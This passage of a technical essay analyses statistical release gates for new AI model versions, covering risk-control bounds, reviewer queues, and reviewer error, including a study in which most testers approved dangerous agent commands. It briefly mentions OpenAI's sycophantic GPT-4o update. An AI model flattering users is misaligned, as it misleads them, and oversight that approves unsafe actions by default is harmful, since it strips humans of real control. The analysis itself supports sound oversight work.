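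Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that selective risk is at most 2.5%. It can calculate an exact upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, from the number of unsafe candidates among those released. (In a spreadsheet, the first one is BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 199).)

| Step | Coverage | Unsafe among released | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 of 200 | 2.4% | pass |
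| 2 | 75% | 4 of 300 | 3.0% | stop |

The company never tests 90% coverage, and the gate releases band 1 only. These bounds are one-sided, so they are lower than the upper ends of the two-sided intervals on the risk–coverage curve.

The result is fragile. If band 1 had contained two unsafe candidates instead of one, the bound would have been about 3.1%, the first test would have failed, and the gate would have released nothing. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds also raises the bound for band 1 to about 3.1%, so a gate using that correction releases nothing even on the actual record.

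The first threshold can also be too strict. If it releases only 50 past candidates, the upper bound is 5.8% even when all of them are sound. That exceeds a 2.5% limit, so the procedure stops immediately. To meet that limit, the first threshold needs to release at least 119 past candidates. The company can choose this threshold by the number of releases, since that number doesn't reveal which ones were unsafe.

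*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the Bonferroni version to question answering, and returns "unattainable" if no threshold passes. This is useful for a release gate because the company then knows to defer everything instead of falling back on a default. The published pseudocode has a mistake that a team could easily copy. The proof fixes the thresholds in advance and divides δ by their number, but the pseudocode tries every observed score at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes. This makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance, which the correction is meant to prevent.

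The choice of bound matters as much as the correction. For band 1, Clopper–Pearson gives 2.4%, while Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that Dong and Shinnou also offer, gives 9.2%. A company that used Hoeffding's inequality would conclude that its record supported no useful limit.

On the same 400 past candidates, the methods give quite different gates:

| Method | What it limits | Limit | Bands released |
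|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | miss rate | 5% | none |
| Conformal p-value | miss rate | 10% | 1 |
| Conformal risk control | false releases among all candidates | 2.5% | 1 and 2 |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | selective risk, with 95% confidence | 2.5% | 1 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni | selective risk, with 95% confidence | 2.5% | none |

A method's name does not reliably indicate which limit it gives. Salem and colleagues use "conformal risk control" to mean a search for the loosest threshold that passes a Clopper–Pearson test, while others use it to mean fixed-sequence testing. A company should ask what the denominator is and whether the limit holds on average or with a stated confidence.

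### Attempts to release more from the same record

Learn then Test is conservative, which reduces coverage, and several papers from 2026 try to recover some of that loss. Lin and Dong offer only an *asymptotic* guarantee, which holds as the number of past cases grows without limit. They require the running total, plus a small margin that shrinks with more data, to be acceptable at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. With a 15% limit, error rates among accepted answers averaged 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. The system kept 46.2% and 58.7% of answers, respectively, 6 to 7 percentage points more than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality.

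With a limit of 2.5%, this rule would release bands 1 and 2 of the four, while Learn then Test would release only band 1. The rule covers more because it doesn't have to prove anything with a sample of 400. It may be a reasonable choice for a company willing to act on its best estimate, but calling the result a "guarantee" then adds little.

Aldirawi and colleagues keep a finite-sample guarantee by adding an explicit allowance for the search over thresholds. With n past cases and m thresholds, the expected loss can exceed the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, the allowance is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. With the company's 400 candidates and four thresholds, it is 6.3 points, more than twice the company's 2.5% limit. Aldirawi and colleagues show that this rate can't be improved in general for conformal risk control,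 so the method suits gates that judge thousands of individual outputs.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bases the allowance on stability instead. If removing any one past case barely moves the threshold, the threshold can't depend much on luck. For selective risk, the allowance is roughly 2K/n when the limit is small, where K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is removed, averaged over possible records. With 400 candidates, each place adds about half a percentage point to the allowance. A good ranking should keep K small, but a company would normally have to estimate K by resampling its own record, and that estimate has no guarantee.

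Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that an allowance on the running total has to be divided by coverage, which makes it larger, before it applies to selective risk. Angelopoulos states the result for selective classification without this division. If the cut-off could move five places, the company would have to allow 2.4 points on the total, and 4.9 points on selective risk at 50% coverage.

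Wang and colleagues try to remove the allowance. They first give an exact counterexample to an earlier rule that took the loosest threshold with an acceptable total. Their replacement starts from a "safe anchor", a threshold whose risk is known to be well within the limit, and loosens it by a few places. The safety margin at the anchor covers the most harm the extra releases could do.

The running example shows how little that helps when the margin is small. If the company knew that band 1's true risk was 0.5%, as measured, the more generous of Wang and colleagues' two formulas would let the gate loosen the cut-off by 2 places in a record of 400 under a 2.5% limit. But the company doesn't know the true risk, and under their certification formula even all 400 past candidates are too few to prove any margin with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments on three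 question-answering datasets, with useful gains over the anchor in some cases and very cautious behaviour when margins were small.

### What no method can certify

Some limits are out of reach however clever the statistics. Suppose a share μ of all candidates is unsafe and the company wants selective risk of at most α. The deferred candidates can't be more than 100% unsafe, so if the gate defers a share a, then μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a. Rearranging gives a minimum deferral rate:

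a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this formula as a first check before any calibration. For the company, with μ at 8% and α at 2.5%, the minimum deferral rate is 5.6%, which only a perfect ranking would reach. Counting only whole bands, the measured curve stays within 2.5% up to 75% coverage, but the company can prove the limit only up to 50%. About 6 points of its 50% deferral rate are therefore unavoidable, 19 come from the imperfect score, and 25 come from the small record. A better test would reduce the 19 points, and more past candidates would reduce the 25.

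Kotte ran the calibration on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, using six open-weight models. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering and classifying questions, and producing structured data. At limits of 20% or less, three versions of the bound certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations. The best version used a betting method, the idea behind e-processes. In the main run, none of the certified thresholds exceeded its limit on the test data.

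Most of the failures came from high error rates and had little to do with the bound. On one set of trivia questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% limit would have required them to withhold at least 78% of answers. On the structured-data task, where the average error was 3%, no answers had to be withheld, and certification was easy. Kotte also combined several confidence scores, but this never achieved certification where the best single score had failed. For a release gate, this suggests lowering the share of unsafe submissions before spending time on a tighter bound.

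These methods also require a minimum amount of human labelling. Cho and Sun, whose workflow releases an AI's answer or hands the task to an expert, use a variant of Learn then Test. They test combinations of a score threshold and a maximum number of attempts and, of those that pass, choose the one that automates the most tasks. Neither a higher threshold nor fewer attempts reliably lowers the error rate, so the combinations have no natural order from safe to risky. Cho and Sun correct for multiple tests with a version of the Holm method, which is less strict than Bonferroni.

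They then prove that the number of expert judgments any method needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the company wants at most a 5% chance of approving a bad workflow and at most a 5% chance of missing a good one. By their formula, the company needs about 540 judgments in the worst case if the true error rate is 3%, and about 2,350 if it is 4%. Running the AI more often doesn't reduce these numbers, because only people can say whether an answer meets the standard.

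By the same calculation, if band 2 keeps its present record, the test at 75% coverage would pass with about 700 past candidates in total. At 8 candidates a week, the company would need to wait another nine months.

### Separate limits for separate groups

Salem and colleagues' single threshold failed when the mix of questions changed. They propose setting a threshold for each group and testing all the thresholds together. Their method, HG-CRC, arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels. It starts with the most specific group and falls back on the broader one if the specific group has no approved threshold or the question doesn't meet it.

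On school science questions with a 10% limit on the error rate, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 trials for one small model, Qwen3-4B. HG-CRC never exceeded it, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%, and the error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the limit. Salem and colleagues call the drop in questions answered modest, which seems to understate it.

They also attribute the 11% to a small calibration set that makes the bound "loose", but a loose bound would produce fewer failures. A more likely explanation is that the single-threshold method searched 100 cut-offs without correcting for the search, and that the error rate on each test half was noisy. Some of HG-CRC's advantage may therefore come from being compared with a weak version of that method.

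The company would have trouble using group limits. If it split its 32 unsafe candidates evenly between prompt changes and new base models, each group would have 16, too few to allow any release at a 5% miss rate. Splitting band 1 into two groups of 100 would put the upper bound on selective risk at 3.0%, above the 2.5% limit, even for a group with no unsafe candidates.

### When the next candidate is not like the last

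Every limit above depends on exchangeability, and Learn then Test needs the slightly stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from the same source. Dong and Shinnou state their result for exchangeable cases, but their proof uses independence. The difference matters when one team resubmits nearly the same model many times, because those results are not independent.

A new generation of models breaks the assumption more directly. The ranking argument works because a new unsafe candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the new base model has become good at the company's tests without becoming safer, and half of its unsafe versions land in band 1, the gate will release half of the unsafe candidates under a rule that was supposed to release at most 10%. The calculation won't show this, because the 32 old scores haven't changed.

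Even a small change to a prompt can make a threshold unreliable. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with one prompt and then reworded the prompt in two ways. A more formal wording made almost no difference, but one that asked the model to reason step by step raised the error rate among its answers to 20%, twice the limit. Setting the threshold again on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which change was harmless, so a company should probably recheck the threshold after any change to the model or its instructions.

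Kotte tested larger changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another of the same type. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests, and adjusting the threshold as results came in did not reduce that number. The tests were harsh. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to meet the limit. A monitor that also received the correct answers for the outputs it withheld stayed within the limit in all 16 tests, and on easier data it still released 65% to 97% of outputs.

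That extra information is essential. Kotte proves that no rule that ever releases anything can guarantee the limit if the system learns outcomes only for the cases it releases and the cases can change arbitrarily. A release gate is in a better position if reviewers make sound decisions on deferred candidates, because those decisions provide outcomes for cases the gate didn't release, though not for those it blocked.

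The most direct solution is to collect a new calibration set for the new generation, but this takes time. In Salem and colleagues' experiments with one model on a new dataset, 25 labelled examples were too few to approve any threshold at a 10% limit. With 50 examples, the model could answer 28% of questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. To prove a 2.5% limit from scratch, the company needs 119 band 1 candidates, all of them sound. At about four a week, that takes 30 weeks, or 47 if one turns out to be unsafe, and the next generation may arrive first. Until it has enough candidates, the company can still use the old thresholds as estimates, but it should not describe them as guaranteed.

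### Average limits and empty ones

Even when exchangeability holds, the conformal p-value limits the miss rate only on average over all the records the company might have collected. In the record it has, all 32 unsafe candidates may have looked risky by chance. If the gate releases only candidates that look safer than all 32, there is a 19% chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. With the 10% limit, the gate releases a candidate even if two past unsafe candidates looked at least as safe, and the chance that the true miss rate is above 10% is 37%.

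A company that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the miss rate to at most 5% needs 59 past unsafe candidates instead of 19. With its present 32, it can have 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10% if it releases only candidates that look safer than all 32. Companies that report a conformal limit to a board or a regulator should say which version they mean, because most readers will assume the stronger one.

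Each of these limits still allows some unsafe candidates through. At 8 candidates a week, the company receives about 33 unsafe candidates a year. A 10% miss rate allows about three of them through without human review, which costs 300 units at the company's prices.

Finally, a gate can satisfy any of these limits by releasing nothing. Cho and Sun count sending every task to an expert as a valid fallback, but note that it automates nothing. For another small model, Gemma 3 4B, HG-CRC kept errors within the limit by answering only 8% of the questions. In Kotte's transfer tests, the few runs that stayed within the limit withheld nearly everything. A claim that a gate meets its 5% limit is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the gate's coverage.

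In the running example, the 5% limit on the miss rate sends all 400 candidates to reviewers. Even if the reviewers catch everything, that costs 800 units, compared with 500 for the cost-based thresholds.

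## Fitting the deferral rate to reviewer capacity

The deferral rate also determines the reviewers' workload. With 8 new candidates a week, the 50% deferral rate based on the company's costs sends four candidates a week to reviewers. Suppose the company has one review team, which completes an average of 2.5 reviews a week. The backlog then grows by 1.5 candidates a week. After 50 weeks, 75 candidates are waiting and a new one has to wait 30 weeks for review, by which time its developers will probably have replaced it.

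The team can keep up with a deferral rate of at most 2.5/8, or 31%. In practice the company has to stay well below that, because long delays build up even before the team reaches full load.

### How delay depends on load

In the simplest queueing model, candidates reach reviewers at random times, at an average rate of λ a week. One team reviews them in order of arrival and can review an average of μ a week, though review times are also random. If λ is below μ, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. The *load*, λ/μ, is the share of time the team is busy.

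| Deferral rate | Reviews needed per week | Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 32% | 4 days |
| 20% | 1.6 | 64% | 8 days |
| 25% | 2.0 | 80% | 2 weeks |
| 28% | 2.2 | 90% | 4 weeks |
| 30% | 2.4 | 96% | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 4.0 | 160% | grows without limit |

Delay rises so steeply because the team can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. Only spare capacity can clear a backlog. At a 25% deferral rate, the team has room for half an extra review a week, so a burst of three additional candidates takes about six weeks to clear. At 30%, it takes about 30 weeks, and another burst will usually come first.

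Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study human review of AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

load/(1 − load) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The first factor is 4 at 80% load and 24 at 96%. The second shows the effect of uneven reviews. In the simplest model c is 1, and at a 25% deferral rate the average wait is 1.6 weeks. If every review took exactly two working days, the wait would be half as long. If nine reviews in ten took one day and the tenth took eleven, the average would still be two days, but the wait would rise to 2.6 weeks. Bursts of submissions, for example before a quarterly deadline, lengthen it further.

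The deferral rate should fit the capacity of the scarcest reviewers. If only one of a company's ten reviewers can judge cyberattack risks, that person may have a long queue while the other nine are free.

### A price for reviewer time

Chow's rule, which defers a candidate when that is cheaper than deciding automatically, assumes that reviewing one candidate doesn't delay another. When reviewers are busy, that assumption fails and a review costs more than 2 units. The remedy is to add a surcharge s to the review cost c. The gate then defers a candidate only if

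min(p × L_R, (1 − p) × L_B) > c + s

and the company raises s from zero until the deferrals fit the team's capacity. This comes from the standard method for minimising a cost under a constraint, in which the surcharge is called a *shadow price*. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that a rule of this form is optimal for any number of people and models with fixed shares of the work. It subtracts a price for each agent's time from that agent's expected accuracy on the task, and gives the task to whoever has the highest result.

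In the running example, where a review is priced at 2 units, reviewing a candidate saves 1 unit in band 2, 6.7 units in band 3 and 3 units in band 4. As the price rises, band 2, where 3% of candidates are unsafe, is the first to leave the review queue, at a price of 3 units. At that price, the release threshold is 3% and the block threshold is 70%. Bands 3 and 4 still go to reviewers, so the deferral rate is 25% and a decision takes two weeks on average. Any price between 3 and 5 units sends the same bands to review. Above 5 units, the gate would block band 4 automatically.

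Bands 3 and 4 need 100 of the 125 reviews the team can do in 50 weeks. Using the other 25 on band 2 would put the team at full load, where the queue never reaches a stable length. The surcharge should therefore also cover the delay that a review causes. In the simple model, one more review adds μ/(μ − λ)² weeks of waiting, summed across all candidates. At a 25% deferral rate, that is ten weeks, about two for the candidate itself and eight for the others. At a 10% rate, the total is less than one week.

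If each week of waiting costs 0.1 units, the surcharge at a 25% deferral rate is exactly 1 unit, so reviewing any more of band 2 would bring no net benefit. If a week of waiting cost 0.01 units, the best deferral rate would still be only 29%. The company therefore needs only a very rough estimate of the cost of delay.

Releasing band 2 raises the number of false releases from one to four per 400 candidates. The total cost, excluding delay, rises from 500 units to 600, so the shortage of reviewers costs the company at least 100 units a year. It could cost much more if the review team also has to investigate each false release. If each investigation takes two weeks, four a year raise the team's load from 80% to 96% and the average wait before a review starts from 1.6 weeks to 12. The company should give the investigations to someone else or include them when it calculates the load.

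If a company doesn't decide how to ration its reviewers' time, the reviewers may do so themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost responds to congestion by checking fewer drafts and spending less time on each. Managers can't see this happening. Raising the release threshold in the gate's code makes the same trade-off where they can see it.

### Hiring, faster reviews and more tests

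The team would have to complete 4.5 reviews a week, 80% more than now, to review band 2 as well and still decide within two weeks on average. The 100 extra reviews a year would prevent three false releases, saving 300 units. Hiring is therefore worthwhile if each extra review costs less than 3 units, including the new reviewers' idle time, and the assumed cost is 2 units. Larger teams also have a small advantage because they can run at a higher load with the same delay, in this case 89% instead of 80%.

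Speeding up the existing team from 2.5 to 3 reviews a week would halve the average delay at a 25% deferral rate, from two weeks to one. An AI assistant that drafts the reviews could do this, but Bartolucci and Vivo show how the average time per review can fall while the queue gets longer, an effect they call the *variance wedge*. Suppose the assistant cuts a review from two working days to one, but 1 review in 20 misses something and takes the team three more weeks to fix. The average time per review falls to 1.75 days, but the average wait before a review starts rises from 1.6 weeks to 1.8, because the rare long cases delay every review queued behind them. A company that tries such an assistant should record the whole distribution of review times, including time spent on later fixes.

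More testing can settle some cases without human review, but it would have to settle half of the deferred candidates to bring the deferral rate from 50% to 25%. In the earlier calculation, doubling the tests from 200 to 400 avoided about 39 reviews for every 100 sound candidates with a 1% failure rate. At that rate, the company would still defer about 30% of candidates, which is barely within capacity and means delays of ten weeks or more. More tests alone are probably not enough, but they become more valuable when reviewers are scarce. For the candidate with 2 failures in 200, another 200 tests were worth 0.85 units when a review cost 2, and they are worth at least 1.5 when a review costs 3.

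### When the queue is full

A queue with a sustainable average load still fills up occasionally, so the company needs a rule for what happens then. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, includes a cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, but notes that the cap protects reviewers without limiting the backlog. To limit the backlog, the institution has to control how much work enters the queue, for example by raising the cost of submitting when the queue is long, as a city does with a congestion charge. If reviews all take about the same time, reordering them only changes who waits.

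If the company keeps its 50% deferral rate, about 75 candidates a year will not fit in the queue. If they are a random selection from bands 2 to 4, about 12 of them are unsafe. The table compares the costs of different rules, excluding the reviews themselves and counting each week of waiting as 0.1 units.

| Rule | Extra cost per year | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 190 units in the first year, 560 in the second, then more | Developers, and users waiting for the new version |
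| Block by default | 630 units | Developers of the 63 sound candidates, and their users |
| Release by default | 1,160 units | Users, and anyone else whom the 12 unsafe candidates harm |
| Review a random sample, and take the cheapest automatic decision on the rest | 380 units | Developers and users |
| Release the overflow from band 2 only | 225 units | Users, through about two false releases |

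Holding everything does the least harm during a short burst of deferrals but works badly under a permanent overload. Holding or blocking a candidate can be unsafe because the old version stays in use, and the candidate may fix that version's worst problem. Releasing by default does the most harm, and most of the people it harms had no say in the decision.

The last row applies the surcharge again, but only as much as necessary. It costs less than a random sample because it uses reviewers' time where a review saves most. A company might still set aside a few random reviews in band 2 to learn what it is releasing without review, though reviewing one band 2 candidate every five weeks would raise the average time to a decision from 2 weeks to 3.3.

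Some systems can take a provisional action instead of only holding a case for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social network that provisionally keeps or removes each post while it waits for a reviewer. A company could similarly offer a model to a small group of users while it awaits review. This makes sense for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but not for one whose weights it would publish, since other people would keep their copies.

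### Letting the price follow the queue

A fixed surcharge is too high when reviewers are idle and too low when they are overloaded. Lykouris and Weng make this criticism of content moderation, which usually applies two fixed thresholds, like those of a release gate. Content moderation operates at a rather different scale, with Facebook reporting 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Their rule sends a post to human reviewers only if the expected loss from deciding automatically, times a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

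In the running example, suppose the gate always defers bands 3 and 4, but defers a band 2 candidate only if the review team has at most one other candidate, waiting or under review. The team then reviews about a sixth of band 2, which prevents one false release every two years, and the average time to a decision rises only from 2 weeks to 2.2. If the company instead reviewed a random sixth of band 2, regardless of the queue, the average would rise to about six weeks. At 0.1 units per week of waiting, the queue-dependent rule saves about 11 units a year compared with releasing all of band 2, which is a small gain but requires only one extra line of code.

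*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the reliability of the system's answers is unknown at first. A language model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then releases the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. It defers when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for a review plus the expected penalty for the congestion the review adds. When the queue is full, it releases the answer by default.

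The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers reviewed at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring at that level too early and never get the reviews that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, the lower end of a confidence interval, so that the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

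The experiments tested this on maths and medical exam questions with small Qwen models. The models' answers were real, but the queue was simulated, and the simulated experts were always right. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. A new question arrived every round, but an expert finished a review in only about one round out of three. The table gives the extra penalty for one model over 100,000 medical questions, compared with a rule that knew the model's accuracy from the start.

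| Rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Considers the queue, estimates accuracy pessimistically | 100 |
| Considers the queue, uses the average accuracy so far | 2,237 |
| Considers the queue, takes the model's confidence at face value | 2,579 |
| Learns the accuracy but ignores the queue | 7,610 |

Ignoring the queue was the worst mistake here, but how much it matters depends on the load. The same model answered 95% of school maths questions correctly, so the system rarely needed an expert. On those questions, the rule that ignored the queue had an extra cost of only 224 units, compared with 100 for the best rule in the table. Considering the queue made no difference when experts could finish every review before the next question arrived.

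A separate simulation fixed the cost of an error at 2 units and varied the cost of a review. Raising the review cost from 0 to 1 lowered the share of deferred questions from 49% to 19% and the share of correct answers from 90% to 80%. At 3 units, a review cost more than any error it could prevent, so the system deferred nothing and got 68% right.

A release gate can use this deferral rule but not the learning method, because 100,000 decisions would take 240 years at 8 candidates a week. The company has to estimate its risks from the calibration set instead, and can then let the surcharge rise and fall with the queue.

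### Reviewers who tire and reviewers who specialise

Capacity also depends on how well people work when they are busy. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system that considers the case and how many cases the reviewer has handled in the session. It sends hard cases to reviewers while they are fresh and leaves more cases to the AI as the reviewers tire. A constraint keeps the total share of deferred cases near a target.

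The reviewers were simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then fell along an S-shaped curve, and recovered before the next session. On four sets of images, the new system beat four methods that assume constant human accuracy. Its accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 74.0% on pictures of everyday objects, compared with 71.0% for the best other method. On the other three sets, the gain was between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. In another test on the everyday objects, the reviewers tired quickly, and their accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases. The new system averaged 71.7% without retraining for that pattern, compared with 67.5% for the best other method.

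Zhang and colleagues also report a "real-world" test, but the reviewer was again simulated and only the fatigue curve came from real data. In the source, a 1997 study of mammogram reading by Cowley and Gale, the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The system again beat its rivals, which suggests that the invented curves were not wildly unrealistic. The test doesn't show how actual reviewers would respond to a system that changes their workload as they tire.

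This kind of fatigue could matter a lot for a gate that judges thousands of individual outputs. It matters less for a gate that judges whole model versions, since a team that does 2.5 reviews a week never does 100 in a row. Most releases can also wait until morning, so when reviewers are tired, delaying the review is better than letting the AI decide.

Reviewers also differ in what they are good at. Wu and colleagues apply their shadow prices by keeping a running count for each agent, which can be a person or a model. The count rises when the agent receives more than its agreed share of tasks, and the system subtracts a multiple of the count from the agent's estimated accuracy. In a simulation, they calculated the correct difference in price between two agents as 0.481, and the method produced 0.471.

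They then compared it with random assignment at the same workloads. Across eight datasets, error rates fell by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points. One test divided noisy photographs between an image classifier and one human annotator, the only agent in these tests that wasn't a model, and errors fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points. This is the closest that any of these methods came to a real reviewer, but the annotator never had a queue or a deadline because the labels were recorded in advance, for 200 images that the test repeated ten times each.

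Wu and colleagues also found that assigning tasks in batches of 100 gave modestly fewer errors than assigning them one by one, because the system could compare the tasks in a batch. The release gate could similarly collect a week's 8 candidates and send reviewers the two that would benefit most from review. This could delay a release by up to an extra week.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different limit, the number of expert opinions needed to *train* a deferral rule. The standard method queries every expert on every training example. The paper's method picks at most one expert per example, and is more likely to query that expert when the rules still under consideration disagree about them. On ten public datasets, it was about as accurate as the standard method with less than 40% of the queries. Much of this saving is automatic, since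 querying only one of 26 experts removes 96% of the queries. The experiments also used artificial experts, each always right about one class and guessing at random on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn.

The idea would still suit a company that wants to know which reviewer is best at which kind of candidate. The company could send each past candidate to one of three specialists instead of all three. But with 32 unsafe candidates on record, each specialist would see only about 11 of them, which is very little evidence for deciding who should review what.

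## Preventing and detecting rubber-stamp reviews

The thresholds and queue calculations so far assume that reviewers always decide correctly. Real reviewers miss some unsafe candidates and block some sound ones, and the worst approve everything. Deferring a candidate to a reviewer who approves everything has the same result as releasing it, but takes longer and costs 2 units more.

### Thresholds for reviewers who make mistakes

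Suppose reviewers miss a share m of the unsafe candidates they see, so that their catch rate is 1 − m, and wrongly block a share f of the sound ones. Deferring a candidate whose probability of being unsafe is p then costs

c + p × m × L_R + (1 − p) × f × L_B

where c, L_R and L_B are the costs of a review, a false release and a false block, as before. Comparing this with the unchanged costs of releasing and blocking automatically, and solving for p, gives the new thresholds. The gate should release if

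p ≤ (c + f·L_B) / ((1 − m)·L_R + f·L_B)

and block if

p ≥ ((1 − f)·L_B − c) / ((1 − f)·L_B + m·L_R)

If m and f are both zero, these are the old thresholds, 2% and 80% in the running example. If reviewers miss 30% of unsafe candidates and wrongly block 5% of sound ones, the thresholds become 3.5% and 19%. The block threshold moves much further because misses do the most damage when candidates are likely to be unsafe.

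| Band | Share unsafe | Cost of releasing | Cost of blocking | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest | Catch rate above which review is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 2.6 | release | none |
| 2 | 3% | 3 | 9.7 | 3.4 | release | 83% |
| 3 | 13% | 13.3 | 8.7 | 6.4 | review | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 17.3 | block | 95% |

Only band 3 still goes to reviewers, and the deferral rate falls from 50% to 15%. Over the 400 past candidates, this policy would have led to a total loss of about 990 units. Keeping the old thresholds with the same reviewers would have led to a loss of about 1,510, more than the 1,120 with no reviewers at all. Most of the damage comes from band 4, where reviewers would have let through 6 of the 20 unsafe candidates, at a loss of 100 units each.

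The calculation uses the same m for every band. Reviewers probably catch a larger share of the defects in band 4, where the defects may be more obvious, but they would have to catch about 95% of them for reviewing the band to be better than blocking it.

Below a certain catch rate, no candidate is worth reviewing. A review has the most to offer at p = 9.1%, where releasing and blocking both cost 9.1 units. At that point, reviewing is cheaper only if

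(1 − m) − f > c × (L_R + L_B) / (L_R × L_B)

The right-hand side is 0.22 in the running example, so the catch rate must exceed the false-block rate by more than 22 percentage points. If reviewers wrongly block 1% of sound candidates, the deferral band disappears when their catch rate is below 23%. The gate should then decide alone, releasing candidates whose probability of being unsafe is below 9.1% and blocking those above it. Even if reviews were free, the catch rate would have to exceed the false-block rate. A reviewer who blocks half of all candidates at random catches half of the unsafe ones but contributes nothing, because the same share of sound candidates is blocked.

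### People who click "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The later account also reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

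To test how reliably human reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

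A catch rate of 13.6% is below the 22-point minimum, so reviewers this careless would be useless at any level of risk in the running example. But there are reasons to expect better from release reviewers. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a permission prompt takes seconds and may come up a hundred times a day, whereas the company's reviewers spend about two days on each candidate. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people pay more attention when a decision has some substance, although it isn't a catch rate, since they can reject a plan because they dislike it. A release review should be more like judging a plan than answering a permission prompt, unless the reviewer is only signing off a page of passing test results.

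### Trusting a wrong recommendation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

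| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped people, so the table doesn't show how many cases they would have rated correctly by themselves. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

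The simulated product was wrong in 30% of the later cases. A real one would presumably be more accurate, but that may not help, because people have more reason to trust an accurate system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) notes that more accurate aids tend to increase the bias, and that attempts to counter it have had little success. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people also become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. An engineer who fits release reviews around a full-time job is in that position.

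A gate that defers doesn't recommend anything, so the bias should be weaker than in the mammogram experiment. But reviewers usually see the test results, and good results can have the same effect as a recommendation. When OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it gave favourable metrics more weight than the doubts of expert testers.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

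Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect among professionals doing their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

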